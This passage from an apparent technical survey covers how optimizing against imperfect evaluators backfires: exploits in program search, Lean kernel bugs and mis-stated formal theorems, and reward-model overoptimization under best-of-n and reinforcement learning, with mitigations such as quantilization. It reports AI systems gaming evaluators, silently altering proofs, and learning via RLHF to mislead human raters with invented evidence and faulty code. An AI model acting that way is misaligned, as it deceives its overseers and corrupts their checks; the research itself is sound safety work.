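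AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), searches in this way. It maintains a population of programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores each one. A language model then writes modified versions of some of the better programs, and the cycle repeats. The score is a number, but it is meaningful only if the program followed the rules of the task, so the evaluator must check that too.

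Selecting one of N independent samples can make an exploit at most N times as common as it is in the base policy. This limit doesn't apply to program search, because a program that contains an exploit can pass it on to its descendants. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its exploit spreads through the population.

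A language model stores data about the text it has already processed, and *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for a program that decides which parts to keep when storage is limited. The evaluator did not check that each program kept the allowed number of parts, and the search found programs that scored well by breaking the limit. The researchers added the check, repaired the programs and tested them again. Another program gained its score by changing code that the search was supposed to leave alone, so the researchers discarded it and reported an earlier program from the same run.

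Such exploits are also a frequent failure pattern with AlphaEvolve, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system for mathematics. One user described a program that created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports unintended exploits from a search for better probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

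A second check can catch some of these programs. The Vesper system has a separate agent read the code of every program that passes evaluation, and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. In the AlphaEvolve study, an agent reviewed each experiment before it began and was good at spotting known loopholes, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. A reviewing agent can miss exploits, so it lowers the false-positive rate, but not to zero.

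### Formal proof

In some parts of mathematics, a search can use a check that has almost no false positives. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Software such as Lean does the checking. Lean's kernel, which makes the final decision, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

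If the false-positive rate is zero, then a = s and the precision ceiling is 100%. Search can therefore remove every error in the reasoning, as long as the policy has some chance of producing a valid proof. A less reliable policy just needs more attempts. This has made very large proofs practical. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in September 2026, took AI 11 days and runs to 13 million lines.

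The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. An outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving the report.

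Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, since its author knew of no case of one catching an error that a kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. By October, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), users could recheck a proof with four additional kernels, one of which comes with a proof of its own consistency. To pass every check, a false proof would now have to exploit a different bug in each implementation, or one they all share.

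Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the formal statement differs from what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows all the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless because no proof of the statement will pass, but a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

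Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a mistake on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the even number, Karazoupis required their sum minus the even number to equal zero, using a form of subtraction that gives zero whenever the result would be negative. This made 3 + 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, and all six kernel checks accepted the proof.

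The risk is greater when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof. A search that keeps whatever passes will tend to favour statements that are easier to prove, including ones weakened by accident. The formal statement then plays the same role as the evaluator in program search, and the search can exploit a gap in it in the same way.

The mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 shows how much still depends on reading the formal statements. According to Xena, about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. But among 290 theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main result. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said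 that the code covered every main theorem.

Even when the formal statement is right, the check covers only the formal proof, not the version written for human readers. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot corrected the mistake without mentioning it and produced a valid proof. The researchers found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. At one point the written proof gives a stronger bound than the closest Lean result. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem.

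Checking a statement can itself be a large task. Xena describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the theorem's formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not yet in Lean's expert-checked library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups, and considered the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement was right.

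## Choosing the best of n answers with a learned reward model

Few requests come with a test suite or a proof checker. For a summary or a piece of advice, the evaluator is usually a reward model, which gives each answer a score instead of a pass or a fail. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and it learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. Best-of-n is the simplest way to use such a model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes best-of-n as "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

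With a pass-or-fail check, accuracy on a single question levels off as the number of attempts grows. A graded score lets any extra sample displace the current winner, so the true reward can also fall.

### A reward model in place of people

Finding the point where the true reward starts to fall takes quality judgements at many values of n, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, built for OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. They defined its score as the true reward.

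The base policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for validation. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. Finally, a proxy chose the best of n answers and the gold model scored it. Because gold scores are easy to obtain, n could go as high as 60,000.

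Results for a single prompt can be erratic, though the average over many prompts is much smoother. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, 300 and 1,000, the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole.

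### The curve for best-of-n

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by KL divergence, using the usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. It gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. The formula is an upper bound, and Beirami and colleagues proved that it is close to exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1. At n = 60,000, that requires every answer to be much rarer than 1 in 3.6 billion, which short answers such as "A sponge" probably are not. The fitted curve for best-of-n is still useful because each n gives a different value of the formula, so the curve can be read as a function of n.

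Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the average gain in gold score over the base policy. For best-of-n, the results fit the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The α term is the initial benefit of selection. The β term grows with the square of d, so it eventually takes over. Gao and colleagues settled on this curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the curve had predicted the results well.

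The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the value of d at the peak. Since KL divergence is d², the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 148 samples. It falls back to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples.

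| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes early. In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the largest possible gain, and the last 10% takes nine times as many. The decline is also slow, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. But these figures are averages over all outputs, so a particular flaw can become much more common while the average is still rising, if the other outputs improve enough to offset it.

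An operator who sees only the proxy score cannot tell when the gold score has peaked. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d while the gold score fell.

### What moves the peak

With a larger reward model, β is smaller, so the gold score peaks later and higher. Both α and β changed roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters, which let Gao and colleagues predict the peak for each size. The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. In the example above, halving β to 0.125 doubles the largest gain and moves the peak from 148 samples to 24 million.

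More training data also helped, although α and β followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the effect of the amount of training data with newer models. They put proxy and gold scores on a common scale and calculated the share of the gain in proxy score that had no matching gain in gold score. At n = 64, this share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

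The same experiment tested whether a reward model is easier to exploit when it shares its origins with the policy. Wang and colleagues built policies and proxies from three model families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and tried every combination. Proxies overrated answers from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but this bias existed before selection and barely grew as n rose to 256. The share of unmatched gain differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between same-family and cross-family pairs. This fits the rule that overrating every output equally does not affect best-of-n. All the proxies learned from the same comparisons, so the result covers only shared pretraining. A reward model trained on the policy's own judgements could behave differently.

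Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence for a general rule.

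*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a clear effect of size in a different setting, where methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to it. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because in direct training the policy is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

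A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can be a misleading guide to how much selection it can withstand. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, whatever their mix of model size and training data. But in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a case where higher accuracy did not lead to better policies. They trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used the judges to train story-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies reached higher peak gold ratings when trained with judges that answered immediately.

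The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The experiment used training instead of best-of-n, but the problem could affect both, because a fixed test set measures average accuracy on ordinary outputs and optimization favours outputs with unusually high scores.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the same reward model in another way. It changes the policy's parameters, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this method, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve:

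R = d(α − β ln d)

α and β have their own values here, and α was about the same for every size of reward model. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. With best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at its peak. The formula can't hold for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite, but Gao and colleagues found that the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

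Rafailov and colleagues found that this curve also fit the results of their direct training methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. A best-of-n curve fit about equally well, so their data do not show that the logarithm is essential.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to go past it. It has done less damage at 6 nats, for example, but this doesn't show that it is safer, because the two methods increase KL in different ways. Best-of-n changes the distribution only by favouring answers with higher scores. Beirami and colleagues cite later work showing that its trade-off between reward and KL is close to the best possible when n is large. Reinforcement learning can also change things unrelated to the score, such as a habitual choice between two equivalent phrases. These changes increase KL without affecting either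 reward.

KL divergence from the base policy can show how strongly a single method has optimized for the proxy score, but it can't rank different methods on this. Suppose two policies are each 6 nats from the base policy. In one, all 6 nats come from changes that raise the proxy score, while in the other, 4 come from irrelevant changes of wording. The first policy is under much stronger selection, even though the KL divergence is the same.

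Gao and colleagues got a fairer comparison by matching the proxy score instead. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning then looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n can still produce different kinds of flaws, because reinforcement learning can build up a habit over many steps, while best-of-n can only select it if it already appears in the base policy's samples. In one combination of policy and proxy, Wang and colleagues traced 35% of the unmatched gain under reinforcement learning to formatting, such as lists and headings, but found no such effect under best-of-n. The habits also depended on the proxy. Policies trained against a Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns, in 97–100% of test questions. Those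 trained against a Llama proxy did so in 17–30%, but left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither proxy could verify facts, but the Qwen proxy rewarded confident detail, while the Llama proxy rewarded advice on where to look.

In these runs the gold score levelled off instead of falling. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a KL divergence penalty that stopped the policy from moving too far.

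### How much selection the training data can support

The 2022 curves do not give a rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model has learned from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from the base policy, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

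√min{ln M, K}

The limit is the smaller of ln M and K. When K is small, the system selects too weakly to use everything the reward model has learned. Increasing K raises the limit only until the system uses all of it.

The proof uses a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of these responses relevant. Aouad and colleagues show that no method can gain more than

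σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The √(2K) factor comes from the rarity of very good responses. In a normal distribution, the share of responses at least t standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−t²/2). Concentrating the policy on those responses moves it about t²/2 nats from the original policy, so a policy within K nats of the original can improve by at most about √(2K) standard deviations. Formally, the gain is at most K/x + xσ²/2 for every positive x. Setting x to √(2K)/σ gives the tightest bound, σ√(2K).

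The part with M comes from counting the responses that the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a new prompt. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could at best pick the highest, and the highest of that many normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

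Aouad and colleagues show that a real procedure can come close to this upper bound. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the procedure draws about e^K of the relevant responses and returns the highest-ranked one, which is best-of-n with n close to e^K. For large budgets and datasets, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound.

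Because of the logarithm, more data brings sharply diminishing returns. If every response were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), using 500 times as much data, 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, would raise the ceiling by only 37%, from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter policy then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, the researchers found the value of n with the highest average gold score and recorded that peak score. The table shows how well different functions of M fit the peak scores for the smallest proxy (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit).

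| Growth of the peak with M | R² |
|---|---|
| √ln M | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is weaker, since the two curves have similar shapes over this range. The square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels were noiseless. With noisy labels, where a third of the preferences differed from the noiseless ones, all the fits were looser, and the plain logarithm fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The law also held even though the gold scores were not normally distributed for any of the four prompts examined in detail.

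This law describes the height of the peak and does not predict a fall after it. A policy with a budget of K nats can use less than the full amount, so a larger budget can never lower the best achievable result. Best-of-n with a fixed n always picks the highest-scoring of the n answers and cannot select less strongly, so with an imperfect proxy it can go past the peak.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with ln(pM). Slower growth wastes some of what the reward model has learned, and faster growth risks overoptimization. Since K is about ln n − 1 for best-of-n, this would let n grow in proportion to pM, the number of relevant comparisons.

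However, the law does not give a usable value of n. The upper bound contains M where the guaranteed result contains √(2M), a difference that is small inside a logarithm but large when converted to samples. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound stops rising at about 1.6 million samples and the guaranteed result at about 2,100. In practice, p is also unknown. The theory therefore suggests that ten times as much data supports between 3 and 10 times as many samples, but an operator still has to find the peak by testing with a better evaluator than the proxy.

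### What a gold model cannot show

All of these experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another model, the gold model. If both models make the same error, it counts as an improvement. In the riddle, for example, the gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so best-of-30,000 beat best-of-10 on the gold model's scores.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design captures the mismatch between the proxy and its labels but misses any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, in which case the results might not carry over to human judgement.

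Researchers can check a gold model against other evaluators, but usually only on ordinary outputs. Raychev and colleagues' gold model matched 79% of preferences inferred from Reddit votes on human-written stories. They point out that this does not show that it agrees with people on stories written by an optimized policy. The gold model may also have favoured the judges that came out ahead, because they gave immediate verdicts as it did. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

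Replacing the gold model with people does not fully solve the problem, because people can also approve wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known solutions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning to train two models. One answered questions about long passages, with rewards from models of human preferences. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how human reviewers usually check code. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes for each program.

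Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. On passage questions that the model got wrong both before and after training against a task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 41% of the earlier answers and 65% of the later ones. For programs, the share of wrong solutions that evaluators accepted rose by 18 points. The trained models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. A gold model that imitated these evaluators would have scored the change as an improvement. The size of the effect may differ for best-of-n, which doesn't train the policy, but best-of-n would still favour any persuasive wrong answers among the samples.

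Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings directly, with several people scoring each summary, translation or story. They proved that when selection is weak, the gain in human rating is approximately A√KL + B × KL, the same form as the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Estimates of A and B from a small set of rated items predicted the gain on other items better than estimates of A alone.

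Choi and colleagues analysed a method that smoothly reweights a fixed set of items by proxy score, and they tested it only up to 0.1 nats. Even best-of-2 usually exceeds that, since the formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2. They also caution that a negative B means only that the gain has begun to level off. Their results support the shape of the curve near its start, but do not show where human ratings would peak or whether they would fall.

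## Why strong selection backfires and how to limit it

The curves Gao and colleagues fitted describe how the true reward rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, but don't explain the fall. An imperfect evaluator is not enough to cause it, because some errors only make selection less effective. For selection to leave the true reward lower than the base policy's, the largest errors must favour bad outputs.

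### Independent normal errors

Write the proxy reward of an output as U = V + X, where V is its true reward and X is the evaluator's error. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances σ_V² and σ_X². Among outputs with proxy reward u, the average true reward is then

E[V | U = u] = k × u, where k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

This holds because the covariance of V − kU with U is σ_V² − k(σ_V² + σ_X²), which is zero for this k. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V − kU averages 0 at every value of U, and V averages ku when U = u.

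The factor k lies between 0 and 1. If the errors vary as much as the true reward does, k is one half. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the output selected by best-of-100 has an average proxy reward of 3.5 and an average true reward of 1.8. The true reward is only about half the proxy reward, but it keeps rising with n.

If the error is normal and independent of the true reward V, a higher score never means a lower expected true reward, even when V isn't normal. This is because the slope of E[V | U = u] is the variance of V among outputs with score u, divided by σ_X², and a variance is never negative.

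### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If that probability is 1/x³, for instance, extreme values are rare but not negligible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a search that accepts only outputs with a proxy reward above some threshold. It shows that the effect of raising the threshold depends greatly on whether the tails are heavy.

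As selection gets stronger, the average true reward of the accepted outputs returns to that of the base policy if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. A very high score then almost always comes from an extreme error, which carries no information about quality. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit, because a very high score is good evidence of a high true reward.

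Limiting KL divergence also fails when proxy rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original policy's outputs score above x with probability 1/x³, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that returns such outputs 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Returning outputs that score above a million once in 100,000 times also adds at least 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy reaches any chosen average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

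Best-of-n can raise a probability at most n-fold, so it would need at least 10 million samples to produce the first of these policies. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, though training may not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together.

They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores that a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model gave to 30,000 random strings of tokens looked roughly normal. So did the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its scores for random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found nothing dangerous, since using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it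 can't rule out rare extreme scores.

### Errors that favour bad outputs

These tests do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, since independent errors with light tails should not cause that. Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors were not independent, and that outputs with large positive errors tended to be bad. They do not say why. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) offers a partial explanation. As n grows, best-of-n finds more outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, and some of them score well for superficial reasons such as formatting.

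Strong selection can backfire even if the evaluator's errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe an evaluator that scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large errors, in both directions, on middling ones. Middling outputs then get almost all of the highest scores. If the large errors fell on below-average outputs instead, strong selection would return below-average outputs.

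This example compares the three kinds of error. The true rewards of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first evaluator adds independent normal noise, also with standard deviation 1. The second is exact, except that it gives a random one in 1,000 answers a bonus so large and variable that quality no longer affects their rank. The third gives such a bonus only to one kind of bad answer, which has a true reward of −2 and makes up one sample in 1,000.

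| Samples (n) | True reward with normal noise | True reward with random bonuses | True reward with bonuses for bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

At n = 100, the noisy evaluator looks like the worst of the three, but it is the only one that still works at n = 10,000. Random bonuses make the true reward fall from its peak, but never below that of the base policy. Only the third evaluator makes selection worse than no selection.

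### Coverage and regret

Huang and colleagues worked out how much rare errors like the third evaluator's can reduce true reward, given ε², the reward model's average squared error under the base policy. They define a selection method's regret as the average true reward of some better policy π* minus that of the method's result.

The regret depends on how far π* is from the base policy. If P(y) is the base policy's probability for output y, their coverage coefficient is

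C = average of π*(y) / P(y) over the outputs of π*

Suppose the base policy is right with probability p, and π* is the same policy restricted to its correct answers. Every correct answer is then 1/p times as likely under π* as under the base policy, so C = 1/p. A large C therefore means poor coverage.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the outputs of π* is at most √(C × ε²), which can be much larger than its error on ordinary outputs. If a base policy is right 1% of the time, for example, then C = 100. A useless reward model that scores every answer 0 is wrong only about the 1% of answers that are correct, so ε² = 0.01. But its error on every output of π* is 1, which equals the bound √(100 × 0.01).

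No selection method can fully escape this problem. Huang and colleagues prove that for every method, and any value of C from 16 up to the largest the base policy allows, there is a combination of true reward, reward model and better policy for which the regret is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, that is 0.25. The bound describes the worst case, so a reward model with the same average error may do much better.

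Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, so by the same inequality, the average error on its winners can reach √(n × ε²), which grows with n. Increasing n makes it more likely to find a good output but also allows more error. Even with the best n, the worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε. Making ε 1,000 times smaller reduces the worst-case regret only about 100-fold.

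However, if π* makes no output more than C times as likely as the learned policy does, a well-chosen n brings best-of-n close to the lower bound. This condition covers tasks where answers are either right or wrong, as in the example of the policy restricted to its correct answers.

Huang and colleagues use a problem with three possible answers to prove that best-of-n can get worse. The version below has C = 10 and ε² = 0.01.

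| Answer | Share of samples | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 1 | 0.78 |
| Decoy | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Other wrong answer | 89.5% | 0 | 0 |

Best-of-n returns the decoy whenever the sample contains it. Its chance of returning the correct answer rises from 62% at n = 10 to 82% at n = 25, then falls to 61% at n = 100 and 0.7% at n = 1,000. The proof uses a different version of the problem for each n, with the decoy just common enough to appear often. It therefore shows that no single value of n is safe for every problem, although each problem has a good value.

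### Quantilization

One remedy is to stop always choosing the highest-scoring output. *New paper* (2015), a post by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a rule called quantilization, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor devised. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward and returns a random one from the top fraction q. In practice, a system can draw n samples and pick at random among the best q × n.

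Quantilization picks at random from the top q × n of n samples, which makes any flaw at most 1/q times as common as in the base policy. If a share p of the base policy's outputs are flawed, then on average at most n × p of those top samples are flawed. Quantilization returns each top sample with probability 1/(q × n), so it returns a flawed output with probability at most p/q. For a fixed q, this limit doesn't depend on n. Best-of-n is the special case q = 1/n, where the limit is n × p and rises with the number of samples.

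The same limit applies to harms that the proxy reward leaves out. In Taylor's example, a system that must make money on the stock market might cause a crash, which its objective doesn't penalize. A random strategy from the top 10% of the base policy has at most 10 times the expected harm of a random strategy from the whole base policy, and one from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

If an operator knows only the average hidden cost under the base policy, quantilization gives the best available trade-off between proxy reward and worst-case hidden cost. In the worst case, the whole cost comes from the outputs whose probability has risen by the largest factor, so that factor determines how high the average cost can go. For a given limit on the factor, average proxy reward is highest when the method multiplies the probabilities of the top-scoring outputs by the limit and drops the rest, as quantilization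 does.

The guarantee assumes that the base policy is reasonably safe. If a disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base policy, a quantilizer with q = 1% may cause it a tenth of the time. *When to Use Quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defends a version of this assumption for a base policy that imitates a human teacher. The teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but should not forget to penalise mistakes they often make themselves. Without some such assumption, no method can guarantee good results.

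Quantilization gets a lower proxy reward because it doesn't favor the best outputs within the top fraction. MIRI also warns that it behaves poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factors can multiply from one decision to the next, as they do when best-of-n selects at every step.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n favours high-scoring outputs less strictly than ordinary best-of-n. The system draws n outputs with proxy rewards r_1 to r_n and returns output i with probability proportional to e^(λ × r_i). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses λ to control how strongly the proxy reward affects the choice. When λ is 0, the system picks one of the n outputs at random, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

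When scores lie between 0 and 1, the system selects a given sample with probability at most e^λ / (e^λ + n − 1), a maximum reached when that sample scores 1 and all the others score 0. A flaw can therefore become at most e^λ times as common, however many samples the system draws. This limit is about 20-fold for λ = 3 but about 400-fold for λ = 6, so it soon becomes too loose to be useful as λ grows.

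With many samples, soft best-of-n approaches the distribution that has the highest average proxy reward for its KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson gets close to the same distribution with only one setting. It runs ordinary best-of-n with n equal to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If proxy rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average proxy reward.

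A method that is efficient in this sense can still overoptimize, because it maximises the proxy reward. The operator has to find a good setting, and Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, for this. It uses outputs with both proxy and true rewards to find the n or λ that gives the highest average true reward. In their experiments, it found the peak in true reward for best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. The main drawback is that someone has to obtain the true rewards, which reward models are supposed to avoid.

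They support this search with a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose that outputs are good if their proxy reward is in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good output 60% of the time at n = 1, 39% at n = 3, 95% at n = 50 and 37% at n = 1,000, so the rate reverses twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the average true reward changes direction at most once from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. An operator who can't be sure of that should test a wide range of settings.

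### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues argue that exponential weights still trust the highest scores too much, and prove that for some problems no setting of such weights reaches the best possible guarantee. Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses weights that grow only in a straight line. It multiplies the base policy's probability for each output y by

w(y) = max{0, (r(y) − λ) / β}

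where r(y) is the proxy reward. The operator chooses β, which controls how cautious the method is. The cutoff λ, which is unrelated to the λ in soft best-of-n, takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The system first draws N samples and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of samples, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β, so a larger N doesn't make the selection stronger.

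Once N is large enough, the regret is at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

The second term is the regret from too much caution, and the third is the regret from trusting the reward model too much. Setting β to about √(ε²/C) makes all three terms equal, so the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. But this requires estimates of C and ε, which an operator rarely has. The method also needs somewhat more samples than a well-tuned best-of-n, roughly in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3).

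The next table applies these rules to the problem with the decoy. The last four rows assume a large number of samples.

| Rule | Correct | Decoy | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 10% | 0.5% | 89.5% |
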